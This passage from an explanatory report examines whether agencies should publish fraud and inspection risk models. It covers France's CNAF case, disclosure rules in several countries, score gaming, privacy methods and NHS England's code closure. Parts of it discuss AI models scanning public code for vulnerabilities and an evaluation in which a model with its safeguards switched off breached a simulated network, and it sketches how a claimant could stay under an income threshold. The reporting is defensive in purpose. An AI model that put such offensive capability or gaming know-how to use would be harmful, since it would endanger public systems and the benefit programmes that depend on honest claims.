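- people with incomes up to the minimum wage, and those in which the claimant or partner was unemployed
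- couples with one or two foreign partners, and households in which the claimant or partner came from outside the EU
- families receiving an allowance for a disabled child.

The new model does not use gender, nationality, disability benefits or single parenthood as inputs, so nobody could have learned from the code alone that these groups get higher scores. The higher scores must come from other characteristics, such as the benefits they receive.

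CNAF told the court that the study was neither reliable nor significant. Its opponents reply that the agency's own statisticians carried it out on the whole population, so sampling error cannot explain the result. They concede that the top 5% is a larger group than the households CNAF checks because of their scores, about 1.9% in 2021. But Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh points out that under the 2018 model, most groups' shares of the top 5% were close to their shares of the checks in 2024. The study is therefore good evidence about who faced checks under the old model, but it can only suggest who will face them under the new one.

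It is weaker evidence that the model treats these groups wrongly, because they may have more overpayments. To find out whether single mothers receive more than their share of needless checks, someone would have to compare their scores with the results of random checks, as reporters did in Sweden. CNAF could do this now with its 12,000 random files and publish only the totals.

In its January note, CNAF mentions an analysis of which groups are over-represented among the highest scores, but gives only the conclusion that the inputs serve a legitimate aim and that limited staff make targeting necessary. The agency already had the figures from *Les personas* by then, but the release did not include the finding that households with a partner from outside the EU were over-represented.

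Two other documents show how much the score matters in practice. In February 2025 CNAF gave the court a table of how many households it had checked within a year of calculating their score. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh reports the following shares:

| Risk score | Checked within 12 months |
|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 28% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 54% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 63% |

CNAF produced the table as evidence that investigators make their own decisions, since they had not checked 37% of the highest-scoring households. The lawyer objects that the table combines different types of check, and offices with different local thresholds, which could hide a stronger effect. The ethics committee's minutes from November 2025 support this objection, as they record that investigators check almost every file in the top 1%. That is plausible, since 1% of households is about 138,000 and the model prompted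 166,000 checks in 2024. CNAF had put the minutes on its website, but not in the code release.

### The ombudsman and the court case

Fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France, asked CNAF to stop scoring claimants. The agency did not reply, and under French law its silence counted as a refusal from 16 September 2024. That October, the organisations asked the Conseil d'État to overturn the refusal. Amnesty International (2024) has published their application in English. Ten more organisations later joined them.

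EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score could itself be such a decision. One of the organisations' arguments is that the same applies to CNAF's score. CNAF replies that a person decides whether to open a check, and that a check only requires the claimant to answer questions.

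France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, rejected the second point in observations to the court on 3 October 2025, describing checks as a source of anxiety and an intrusion into private life. It found that CNAF had not given enough information to show that checking some protected groups more often was necessary and appropriate, and that the agency "has not demonstrated the absence of indirect discrimination".

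La Quadrature du Net describes this as confirmation of serious discrimination, but the ombudsman found only that CNAF had failed to justify its practice, not that every difference between groups was unjustified. The distinction could matter little in court, because under French discrimination law claimants need only present facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then prove that its practice is justified. CNAF argues that this rule does not apply here because the organisations do not represent identified victims. If the court disagrees, CNAF will have to justify the differences, and the code it published will not be enough.

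The ombudsman wrote three months before the release, so its findings concern the 2018 model. The case also mainly concerns that model, because CNAF was using it when it refused to stop. The publication gave the organisations an additional claim. If the judges find the original refusal lawful, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh asks them to end the scoring from 1 January 2026 because of the new model's inputs. According to the same filing, CNAF was still defending the secrecy of its code in court five days after publishing the new model, and did not mention the release.

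The court told the parties it would stop accepting written arguments at the end of January 2026, and La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing that spring. The group wants the judges to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would apply to benefit agencies across the Union.

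## Rules that require or prevent publication

CNAF published its code during a lawsuit, although France had treated source code as a public record since 2016. Several other governments have standing rules about what agencies must disclose. Most require a description of a model and some cover its code, but they rarely make the trained model or the training data public. Their exemptions are widest for policing and fraud control, where a wrong score can do serious harm.

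### France's digital republic law

Under France's Law for a Digital Republic, passed in October 2016, source code is an administrative document. Anyone can ask an agency for it and, if the agency refuses, can go to the commission on access to administrative documents and then to court.

The law also requires an agency to tell people when it uses an algorithm to make a decision about them. If they ask, the agency must tell them which data it used and how much weight each factor had in their case. Agencies with 50 or more staff must publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use for such decisions.

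These duties do not apply if disclosure would interfere with preventing or investigating offences. That exception helps explain how CNAF could withhold the code of its current model for years while the law was in force.

### American rules on sharing code

American federal rules on code mostly require agencies to share it with each other. This approach began with the 2016 Federal Source Code Policy, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget. Agencies had to make new custom-developed code available across government, but a three-year pilot required them to release at least 20% of it to the public.

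Congress made the sharing requirement law in the *Source Code Harmonization and Reuse in Information Technology Act* (2024), or SHARE IT Act. Agencies must keep their custom code, and the documentation and other files needed to build, test and run it, in a repository that federal employees can use. The repository can be private, and the public is entitled only to metadata, such as the contract number and a link to the repository, which outsiders may not be able to open. The Act applies to code that federal employees write or revise from late June 2025, and to code from contracts put out to tender since then.

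The limits fit the bill's aims, which *Senate Report 118-213* gives as efficiency, security and innovation. Remy DeCausemaker, who leads open-source work at the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, estimated in GovCIO Media's *New SHARE IT Act Mandates Federal Code Sharing to Cut Software Costs* that reusing 1% of the agency's code would save $5 million. Agencies can make these savings without showing the code to anyone outside government.

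The Act defines source code as commands that a computer can execute. A table of coefficients does not clearly fit that definition, though it might count as one of the other files needed to run the program.

The White House memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) requires federal agencies to share custom AI code with each other, including models and their weights, if the application is in active use. Agencies must also release AI code to the public "where practicable". The sentence on public release mentions only code, so it is unclear whether agencies must publish trained models too. Agencies must list training data in their data inventories if open-data law requires it.

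The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so someone who wants unpublished code still has to make a records request. These federal rules do not bind cities, and Chicago could lawfully have left its inspection model unpublished if its prize money had not come with an open-source condition.

### Canada, Britain, the Netherlands and the EU

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, issued in 2019, applies to federal departments. Before launching a system, a department must complete a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels, and publish the result. The directive also calls for departments to release custom code that the government owns, with exceptions. Departments must also publish information on how well a system is meeting its program's objectives, whereas most rules of this kind require only a statement of the system's purpose.

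Britain has separate rules for publishing a tool's source code and publishing a description of the tool. The government's Service Standard requires teams that build digital services to make new source code open or give a convincing reason why they can't. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form for describing tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with the public directly. The government made it mandatory for central departments in 2024 and publishes the completed records online.

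The Dutch algorithm register opened in December 2022, but agencies were not legally required to use it. They write their own entries, which allowed Amsterdam to keep describing its fraud model as fairer than caseworkers after a pilot had failed to show this.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets up a public database of high-risk AI systems. Companies must register the systems they supply, and public bodies must register the ones they use. The high-risk list includes systems for deciding who qualifies for public benefits, but not those for restaurant inspections. An entry gives a system's purpose and a short account of its data and logic. A public body adds a summary of its assessment of how the system affects fundamental rights. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the European Commission and national authorities can read.

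These obligations have not started yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's regulator, confirms that this date applies to the listed high-risk systems, including those used for benefits.

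The table shows what each set of rules makes available to the public, before any exemptions.

| Rules | Description | Source code | Trained model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2016 law | Online | On request | Weights, for the person affected | Not specifically required |
| US, SHARE IT Act | Metadata about the code | Only if the agency chooses | Only if the agency chooses | Not required |
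| US, 2025 memorandum and inventories | Online | Where practicable | Unclear | Only if open-data law requires it |
| Canada | Online | If the government owns it | Not required | Not required |
| UK | Online | For new digital services | Not required | Not required |
| Netherlands, register | Online | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| EU, AI Act database | Online from December 2027 | Not required | Not required | Not required |

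### How the exemptions work

Many American exemptions come from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets agencies withhold trade secrets. It also lets them withhold law enforcement techniques if disclosure could help people break the law. The SHARE IT Act exempts any code that an agency could refuse to release under FOIA, as well as classified code and the code of national security systems and intelligence agencies. An agency's chief information officer can exempt more code, for example if sharing it would put someone's privacy at risk. The government must publish a list of these discretionary exemptions, but the SHARE IT Act does not require a public list of the automatic ones.

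Vought's memorandum adds a broader exception, under which an agency need not share code, even with other agencies, if doing so would create an "identifiable risk to agency mission, programs, or operations". A benefits office could use this exception whenever it thought claimants might learn to avoid detection. The exception does not require the office to weigh that risk against the public interest, as Spain's Supreme Court did with BOSCO.

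The rules for AI use case inventories, the lists of AI systems that federal agencies publish each year, are stricter about withholding information. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) directs agencies to leave out only the details they cannot release and to publish the rest of the entry. Agencies may not withhold an entry to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. However, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish an inventory.

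The Justice Department withheld some sensitive details from its *AI Inventory* (2025), which covers 2024, but said it preferred partial release to leaving systems out. It has acknowledged that its latest inventory is incomplete, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent tally, counts 24 withheld entries across the government and none from Justice. That count doesn't include systems that agencies left out altogether, so it cannot show how much is missing.

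### What a contract can rule out

Trade secrets restrict publication most when an agency buys its model. Suppose a city hires a company to score benefit claims. The company has already written its scoring software at its own expense, and uses it to train a model on the city's past claims. Under the contract, the city may use the scores but may not disclose anything the company considers a trade secret. The city owns the claim records, but it cannot publish the code or the trained model, and might not have a copy of either.

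Vought's memorandum requires an agency without access to the code, model or data to test a high-impact system in some other way, such as by sending it queries or giving the company test cases and getting the results back. Such an agency cannot give the model to outsiders who ask for it, even if its staff want to.

American rules do little to prevent contracts that forbid agencies from releasing code. The SHARE IT Act excludes commercial software. For custom software, it requires agencies to obtain the right to share, use and modify the code within government, but not the right to publish it. The memorandum excuses agencies from releasing code if a contract forbids it, so an agency can agree to secrecy when it buys a model and later cite the contract to refuse release.

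This could affect a large share of systems. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors had helped to develop 72% of the fully deployed systems whose entries reported who built them, though most entries did not report this.

A city could avoid the problem by putting these terms in the contract:

- The city gets unlimited rights to the custom code and the trained model. In federal contracts, unlimited rights include distributing copies to the public.
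- The company lists its existing software and keeps it separate from the custom work. The city can then publish the custom part even if the rest stays secret.
- The city owns the training data, including any cleaning and labelling by the company, as Vought recommends for federal contracts.
- The company supplies dated scores in a standard file format. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the companion memorandum on buying AI, favours open formats over "obscure proprietary technologies or licensing".
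- The city can test every version of the system, let outsiders test it and publish what they find. Canada's directive requires departments to keep the right to test proprietary systems and to authorise outside audits.

The first term would allow the city to open-source the model. If the company refuses that term, the last two would still allow checks for fairness and feedback loops. The city has the most bargaining power before it signs, while other companies are still competing for the work.

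Agencies can keep software secret whether they buy it or develop it themselves. New York's crime lab, for example, developed its own DNA program and called it proprietary.

### How much agencies report

The American inventories give the fullest picture of compliance. They listed 710 systems in 2023 and 3,611 in 2025, from 41 agencies. Part of that growth came from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries in 2024 to 425 in 2025, which accounts for more than a quarter of that year's total increase. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman attributed the agency's rise to the inclusion of research projects rather than to a large change in its use of AI.

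Agencies must give more information about systems they consider high-impact, meaning their output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. They classified 445 systems as high-impact and decided that another 110, which belong to types presumed to be high-impact, did not meet the definition. Many agencies said this was because the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

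Sorelle Friedler, who helped develop an urn model of policing feedback loops, later worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. She told FedScoop that the phrase could be a loophole, because AI usually informs a person who then decides. She said it would be easier to ask whether a system is part of the decision-making process at all. A model that selects people for fraud investigations could easily fall outside the current definition, since an investigator decides what happens next.

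Offices within the Department of Homeland Security already differ on which systems count as high-impact. According to Brookings, Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not count a system as high-impact if its output was not the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection labelled some systems high-impact even though it noted that their output was not the only basis. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the 2025 memorandum makes consistency harder by leaving more to each agency's discretion.

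Even for systems they had labelled high-impact, agencies left out much of the information OMB asked for. Brookings found that over 85% of those in use lacked some of the required information about managing risks. AI Analytics reports that about 71% of the answers on each safeguard were blank, and that only 16 of the 445 systems had an established appeal process. The AI Analytics figures measure compliance less exactly because they include systems not yet deployed, for which OMB does not require answers, and a blank does not prove that an agency skipped a test.

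It is harder to say how often the public can access the code. The inventory form has a field for a link if the code is open source. *AI in Action*, a government overview of the 2024 inventory, states that over 40% of entries involved custom code, "much of which is publicly available", but gives no figure for the public share. Anyone can count the links in the inventory file, but a linked repository may not contain a trained model or data.

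### What records requests found in Britain

Records requests have revealed far more about the models used by Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) than the department had volunteered. It uses one to flag risky applications for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. People often ask for an advance because the first regular payment can take six weeks.

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, Currie and Spring (2025) analysed 51 requests about DWP's fraud detection made since 2018 through the website WhatDoTheyKnow. DWP answered seven in full and 24 in part, refused 16 and said it did not have the information for the other four. It usually justified refusals with the law enforcement exemption, arguing that fraudsters could use the information to get around its checks.

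The answers still showed that DWP had trained the model on past applications for advances and was developing four others, to detect undeclared partners, earnings, housing circumstances and savings. DWP also disclosed that it sends caseworkers a random sample of applications the model has not flagged, without telling them which these are.

The most important document was a fairness analysis from February 2024, which found bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP released it, with some redactions, to a person who had asked that August. DWP had refused two similar requests after completing the analysis, and it also refused to disclose the model's error rate.

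In four cases, DWP released documents only after the requester complained to the Information Commissioner, who enforces the freedom of information law. Others who asked for the same documents and accepted a refusal got nothing. Currie and Spring want DWP to post the released documents on the government's transparency website, so people no longer have to piece them together from old requests. Their sample covers only one website, so DWP may have disclosed more elsewhere.

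### What a register entry lets anyone check

Chicago's inspection model is a good test case for the American form, though the city is not required to complete it. An entry for the model would describe its purpose, output and training data, and name any demographic variables among its inputs.

The answer about demographic variables would be "none", because the model does not use race, sex or age. A reader would learn nothing about the six groups of inspectors or the parts of the city where the model delayed inspections. The form covers only variables that a model uses explicitly, so it also would not reveal patterns like the one by nationality in CNAF's newest model. If a model is high-impact and in use, the agency also has to report whether it tested the model before deployment, but it does not have to report the results for each group.

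The entry would be slightly more useful for spotting feedback loops. A reader who knew that the model is trained on past inspections and sets the order of new ones could see that a loop was possible. They could not tell whether one had formed, because the form has no field for records of scores or inspections.

The form could even mislead readers about what a model achieved. It has a field for expected benefits but none for what happened after deployment, so Chicago could enter its seven-day gain without mentioning that the figure came from a simulation. Canada's requirement to publish results would help more, but an outsider would still need the underlying records to find out whether the model had caused an improvement.

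Outsiders can run their own tests if the entry links to a repository like Chicago's, and even an entry without such a link can help people write better records requests. At an event run by mySociety, the charity behind WhatDoTheyKnow, Gabriel Geiger of Lighthouse Reports advised starting with basic facts such as a system's name, its data and its supplier, because agencies often reject vague requests as too broad. Geiger next asks for standard documents such as impact assessments and contracts, then for lists of inputs, weights and performance evaluations, and finally for source code and training data, which agencies most resist releasing. A complete American entry would supply the basic facts and sometimes a link to a privacy assessment, so an outsider could skip the first round of questions.

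## Reasons to withhold: gaming, privacy and security

Agencies that refuse to publish a model usually argue that people could learn to avoid detection, that the records could expose individuals, or that attackers could use the code to break into government systems. These reasons apply to different materials. People can use a model's coefficients to lower their risk scores, training records are the main threat to privacy, and attackers look for flaws in program code. An agency with a good reason to withhold one of these materials may have little reason to withhold the others.

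### Gaming the score

Gaming means lowering a risk score without lowering the actual risk. A restaurant owner who repairs a refrigerator isn't gaming Chicago's model, even if the restaurant's score falls after the next inspection, because the repair also makes the food safer.

Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. In the basic model, the agency announces how it calculates scores, and each person decides whether to change any inputs before the agency sees them. Write x for a person's true inputs, x′ for the changed ones, q for the chance of a check with each set of inputs, L for what the person expects to lose in a check, and c for the cost of the change. The person makes the change if

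L × (q(x) − q(x′)) > c(x, x′)

CNAF's figures for its previous model give a rough idea of how much a household could gain by lowering its score. Within a year, the agency checked 54% of households with scores between 0.7 and 0.8, and 28% of those between 0.6 and 0.7. If a household in the higher band expected to repay €1,000 in benefits if checked, moving to the lower band would save it €260 on average. The household might lie to lower its score if lying cost nothing, but it would not give up €300 of benefits to do so.

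Publishing the coefficients makes a model easier to game because people can then tell which changes would help them. It has much less effect for inputs that people can't practically change. The table sorts some inputs from Chicago's model and CNAF's newest one by how hard they are to change.

| How hard to change | Chicago | France |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Garbage cart requests nearby | Corrections to pre-filled income; whether the claimant declares a partner |
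| Possible at a real cost | Alcohol and tobacco licences; violations at the last inspection | Total benefits; income; whether a partner works |
| Out of the person's control | Inspector group; weather; time since last inspection | Children's ages; past changes in benefit entitlement |

Chicago's restaurants have little to gain from gaming the model. An owner could lower a restaurant's score by filing false requests for garbage carts, but cancelling out the effect of an alcohol licence would take an increase of about 103 units in the model's measure of local requests. Giving up the licence would cut the model's estimated odds of a critical violation by about a third, but the restaurant would lose its drinks sales in exchange for a somewhat later inspection, which would happen anyway. A careless owner would benefit far more from knowing the inspection date than from knowing the model's coefficients.

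French claimants have more to gain, since a household with a low score may avoid a check altogether. But many changes that would lower a score also cost the household money. It can reduce its total benefits only by giving some up, and a claimant who falsely reports a higher income will usually receive less. Not declaring a jobless partner would remove a multiplier of 1.3, but a check could uncover that false declaration.

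The input for corrections to pre-filled income is the easiest to game. Its multiplier of 2.9 applies only to reductions that average more than €150 a month. A dishonest claimant who knew this could keep the reductions to €140 a month and avoid the multiplier. The threshold would then limit the fraud, but the claimant could still hide €3,360 of income over two years. Publication could also lead honest people to leave an employer's mistake uncorrected for fear of a check.

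Direct evidence of gaming after a government published a risk model is hard to find. The closest case comes from Colombia, where officials gamed the poverty scores that the government calculated from a household survey. Households with scores below a cutoff qualified for social programmes. The economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that scores suddenly bunched just below the cutoff around the time local officials received the formula. The bunching was greater where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were using eligibility to win votes.

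That is good evidence that people will exploit a formula when they know it, can easily change the inputs and have a fixed cutoff to aim for. It is weaker evidence against open-sourcing, because the formula went to the officials who could abuse it. Camacho and Conover could detect the abuse because they had the scores, which an agency that kept everything secret would not have given them.

Chicago's model has been public since 2015, and neither outside team reported that restaurants had gamed it, though neither looked for this. France may soon provide better evidence. CNAF had long cited gaming as a reason for secrecy, but it published its new coefficients in January 2026. If claimants are exploiting the income threshold, CNAF should start to see an unusual number of corrections averaging just under €150 a month.

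Some secrecy may still be sensible. *NHS Goes To War Against Open Source* (Eden, 2026) quotes a passage of Britain's Service Standard that lets teams keep some code closed for security reasons, "for example code that protects against fraud". An agency could apply that exception narrowly by publishing the inputs, the method and most of the code, and withholding only a few thresholds. But this weakens outside checks. For example, someone who couldn't see the 97% threshold in New York's DNA program would not have known how often it dropped data.

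An agency could instead publish each version of its model only after replacing it. Fraudsters would then learn less about the current version, but outsiders would find faults too late to help the people the old version had scored.

Random checks make both compromises safer. If the agency checks a random sample of low-scoring claims and finds that errors are becoming more common, people may be gaming the score. The agency can then retrain the model on those cases and rely more on inputs confirmed by someone other than the claimant, such as wages reported by employers.

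### How records and models reveal people

A few ordinary facts can identify someone in training records even after names are removed. Suppose a city publishes records of its 30,000 welfare recipients without names, but with each person's age, gender, number of children and neighbourhood. With 50 ages, two genders, five family sizes and 20 neighbourhoods, there are 10,000 possible combinations, or an average of three people for each. People are not spread evenly across these combinations, so many would belong to only one person. A neighbour who knew those four facts about such a person could find their record and read the rest of it, including any debts or past investigations.

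Fraud models often use far more than four inputs, so nearly every row in their data may be unique. The records that Rotterdam released by accident had no names or postcodes, but someone who already knew enough about a person could still have found that person's record.

A trained model usually reveals much less than the data it was trained on. Chicago's 16 published coefficients summarise 17,075 inspections, and nobody could use them to reconstruct a particular visit. But if only one person in the data has a certain trait, the coefficient for that trait mostly reflects what happened to that person. Some types of model also store training records in the model file.

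Some models fit the cases they were trained on much more closely than new ones. Someone could enter a neighbour's details into such a model and, if it gave an unusually confident answer, infer that the neighbour was in the training data. If the agency had trained the model on fraud investigations, this would suggest that the agency had investigated the neighbour.

### Chicago's compromise

According to Kannan and colleagues, the model Chicago's health department uses has a separate input for each inspector, so publishing its coefficients would have publicly ranked the inspectors by how often they cite critical violations. The city used those coefficients to sort the inspectors into six groups, then published a version of the model with the groups in place of individual inspectors. It also withheld the date ranges of its inspection cycles.

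Kannan and colleagues call this arrangement "pragmatic privacy". Outsiders can study a model nearly identical to the real one, but they can't perfectly predict the schedule or tell exactly which inspector will visit a restaurant.

The groups protect inspectors less than they seem to. The published data show which group made each visit, so an owner who remembers which inspector came on a certain day could look up that inspector's group. The purple group may also be very small. If about three dozen inspectors shared the 17,075 training inspections equally, each would have done about 474. The purple group did 1,174, about as many as two or three average inspectors.

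This compromise prevented outsiders from following individual inspectors. Seeing what happened when an inspector moved to another district would have helped them distinguish strict inspectors from dirty kitchens. They also could not test whether hit rates rose after 2015 because the same inspectors became stricter or because new ones arrived. Numbering the inspectors instead of grouping them would have allowed this, but an owner who matched one visit to a name could then have looked up that inspector's whole record.

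Because the city grouped inspectors by their coefficients, someone who happened to visit several unusually bad restaurants could have ended up in the purple group by chance. That would have exaggerated the differences between groups in the training data. In the later test period, however, inspectors found critical violations at 43% of the establishments that Kannan and colleagues say the purple group had inspected last. That is close to the group's 41% hit rate in the training data, which suggests a lasting difference rather than luck. The evidence is indirect, though, because other inspectors may have made those later visits.

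Withholding the cycle dates made it harder to check the seven-day claim. The public data show when each past inspection took place, but not the period in which it was due. So outsiders can't tell which inspections the city could have brought forward, and their simulations may move an inspection to a date when no inspector would have gone. The city could reduce the problem by releasing the dates of old cycles, though owners might use them to guess the dates of the next one.

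### Testing records that outsiders cannot see

Records about families need much stronger protection than records about restaurants. An agency can still let outsiders test its model by giving them synthetic data or access to a secure research environment, or by running their code for them.

Synthetic data are invented records with many of the same statistical patterns as the real ones. Anyone can download and explore them, as a student in Delft did with the synthetic records for Rotterdam. But they contain only the patterns that the software generating them copied. If it reproduced the average scores of women and of migrants, but not those of migrant women, a test for bias against migrant women would be meaningless.

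Synthetic data can also leak information if the software copies a real person's record too closely. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise. Take two sets of records, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record, and let S be any set of possible results. The method M that produces the results must satisfy

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn about one person. If ε is 0.1, including someone's record can raise the probability of any result by no more than about 11%. But at that setting, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 14 to a simple count. That hardly matters for a group of 5,000 people, but it would make a count of 12 useless. Strong privacy therefore prevents anyone from checking whether the model treats people in the smallest groups fairly.

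In a secure research environment, approved researchers analyse the real records on a computer that the agency or another trusted body controls. They can take out tables and charts once staff have checked that these don't identify anyone, but they cannot copy the records. This is the best of the three methods for exploring data, because researchers can follow up anything odd, such as a code that nobody can explain. However, researchers need approval, which could exclude journalists and critics.

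Secure access also depends on people following the rules. The group medConfidential, which campaigns for the privacy of NHS patients, argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that research on medical records is trustworthy because of the rules. It complains that researchers are working around patients' choices about their records.

The third method is to have the agency run outsiders' code and send back the results, as Amsterdam did for reporters. The agency keeps the records, but outsiders have to trust the totals. The agency must also watch for combinations of questions that reveal one person. For example, someone might ask how many single mothers in a district the agency has investigated and get the answer 12, then ask for the number excluding those aged 41 and get 11. Anyone who knows the only 41-year-old single mother there can then tell that the agency investigated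 her. The agency can prevent this by withholding very small counts and any answers that would let someone work them out by subtraction.

| Method | What outsiders gain | What they give up |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Freedom to explore and share | Confidence that rare patterns are real |
| Secure research access | Direct use of the real records | Access without approval |
| Agency runs the code | Results from the real records | A way to confirm the results themselves |

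Combining the methods makes up for some of these losses. For example, Kannan and colleagues' proposal for Chicago pairs simulated data with a final run by authorised staff. If the agency also let an independent body, such as its supervisor, rerun the same code in a secure environment, the public would not have to rely on the agency's totals.

### NHS England's order to close its code

Security became the most pressing of the three objections in 2026. On 29 April NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, issued staff guidance called SDLC-8. According to Eden, who once led work on open technology at NHSX, the health service's former digital unit, the guidance made all code repositories private by default. A team could keep a repository public only if it had an "explicit and exceptional need" and the Engineering Board approved.

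The rule took effect on 11 May, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). Teams had until 6 May to declare that they needed an exemption. NHS England said the restriction was temporary while it assessed the effects of rapid progress in AI.

Its reasoning was that AI models can now read and interpret code on a large scale, so a public repository reveals more than it used to, including design decisions and details of how systems are set up. The note mentioned Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find vulnerabilities in software. *Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026), a brief by two open-source advocates that strongly opposes the order, reports that the order followed vulnerabilities NHS England had learned about through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive work. On this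 account, NHS England was responding to flaws in its own software as well as to a general warning.

On 14 May the Government Digital Service, which sets standards for government technology, gave departments the opposite advice in *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. It accepted that source code helps attackers work faster and that AI may increase this advantage. But it judged that the advantage is usually small compared with the effect of the flaws themselves and how long they take to fix, since attackers can also find flaws by probing a running service.

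The guidance tells teams to keep code open by default. Teams that want to withhold some of it should write a short threat model that identifies the attacker, what the attacker would gain from publication and how harm could realistically result. They should keep each exception narrow and review it periodically. Public code also needs a named owner, a contact for people who find flaws, automatic scanning and deadlines for repairs. A team that cannot meet this standard should get the staff it needs or retire the system, because making the code private leaves the flaws in place.

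This advice is hard to follow for an organisation short of engineers. In Digital Health News' *NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages*, an unnamed source working with NHS England said the organisation did not believe it had the capacity to maintain open source software. An NHS England spokesperson instead said the pages were removed as part of a routine clean-up.

Six months later, NHS England had not reversed course. Näder (2026) reports in *Public code does not stay public by itself* that four NHS-related organisations had withdrawn about a third of their repositories since May, including at least 152 since the start of September. Näder works for the Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns against such closures, but the count comes from a public list of missing repositories, so anyone can check it.

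Saif Abed, a cybersecurity adviser, told Digital Health News that NHS England's decision to close the code was a sensible temporary step, but he also called for a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to deal with it. As of September, Kimmich and John knew of no published threat model.

### How much public code helps an attacker

There is now strong evidence that AI can find real flaws in public code. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a month-long test in which teams from nine government organisations used advanced AI models to scan public repositories. The teams identified 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could let an attacker bypass a login, obtain data or run malicious code. The AI use cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. The teams fixed every critical weakness and found no evidence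 that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

The government has since reported larger numbers. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reports that two pilots examined 548 repositories in 18 departments and produced 1,352 findings. The government has not published how many were severe, so the total is a poor measure of how much danger the departments were in.

Publishing code can itself create a security risk, as one weakness found in the month-long test shows. A repository for an important digital service ran an automated process whenever someone posted a specially structured comment on a proposed code change. An outsider could put commands in the comment, and the process would run them, possibly revealing passwords that could be used to take over the repository. Outsiders could not have posted the comment in a private repository.

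People also publish secrets by accident. *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the security company ControlPlane found leaked credentials or other vulnerabilities in two-thirds of 349 codebases from 33 public bodies. The Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals, had left a login credential on GitHub for 18 months. The credential still worked when ControlPlane tested it, and gave access to the organisation's internal document sites.

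These findings partly support NHS England. Closing a repository takes minutes, while fixing everything an AI scan finds can take months. The Cyber Coordination Centre's teams found that AI reports possible flaws much faster than people can check them. An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, so a short closure could give defenders time to catch up.

But withholding code still leaves the service that runs on it visible to attackers. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's models tried to break into a simulated company network. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and the testers had not planted a way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs with the model's safeguards switched off.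 The test did not measure how much published code would help an attacker, but it shows how dangerous a capable attacker has become, which makes it more urgent to repair systems whether or not their code is public.

Internal repositories are a larger source of exposed secrets, such as passwords, than public ones, figures reported by SecurityBrief UK indicate. The figures come from GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding exposed passwords. Staff may be less careful with code they expect nobody else to read, and anyone who breaks into a private repository can then find the passwords they left in it.

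Closing code also has less effect once other people have copied it. In *The Code The British Government Doesn't Want You To See (Any More)* (List, 2026), a technology writer describes an online archive of repositories that the British government has removed. Attackers can study these copies. Closure hides later versions from attackers, which could protect new code, but it also hides them from reviewers.

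It is also unclear how NHS England could tell when to end a temporary closure. Kimmich and John cite a July 2026 analysis by the AI Security Institute, which found that models anyone can download were four to five months behind the leading closed models at cyber tasks. An organisation that waits for the threat to pass will therefore face attackers with better tools. A closure makes most sense if it has an end date and the organisation uses the time to make repairs.

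Openness helped the defenders in the month-long test because departments had vetted the public code before release and could give it to AI companies' models with little further review. The government plans to extend the scans to closed code, which it may need to check more before sharing.

### Code that runs a service and code that scores cases

All this evidence concerns systems that attackers could reach or passwords that could let them in. The code behind a website takes input from strangers, checks their passwords and fetches personal records, so a flaw in it can let someone in from anywhere in the world. McElroy (2026) reports in *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings* that the British government took the sites down in October 2026. The BBC and local councils were also rushing to protect their services, which suggests that the problem was not limited to code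 that one department had published.

The code for a predictive model often has no public interface. In Chicago, a program calculates the scores each night and produces a list for a manager. Restaurant owners have no login page or form where they could enter a malicious command. A mistake in the program would likely lead to a badly ordered list rather than a stolen database, and the city hoped outsiders would find mistakes of that kind.

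The security argument still applies to some parts of such a system:

- A script may contain the password for the database that holds the training records, or the internal address of a server.
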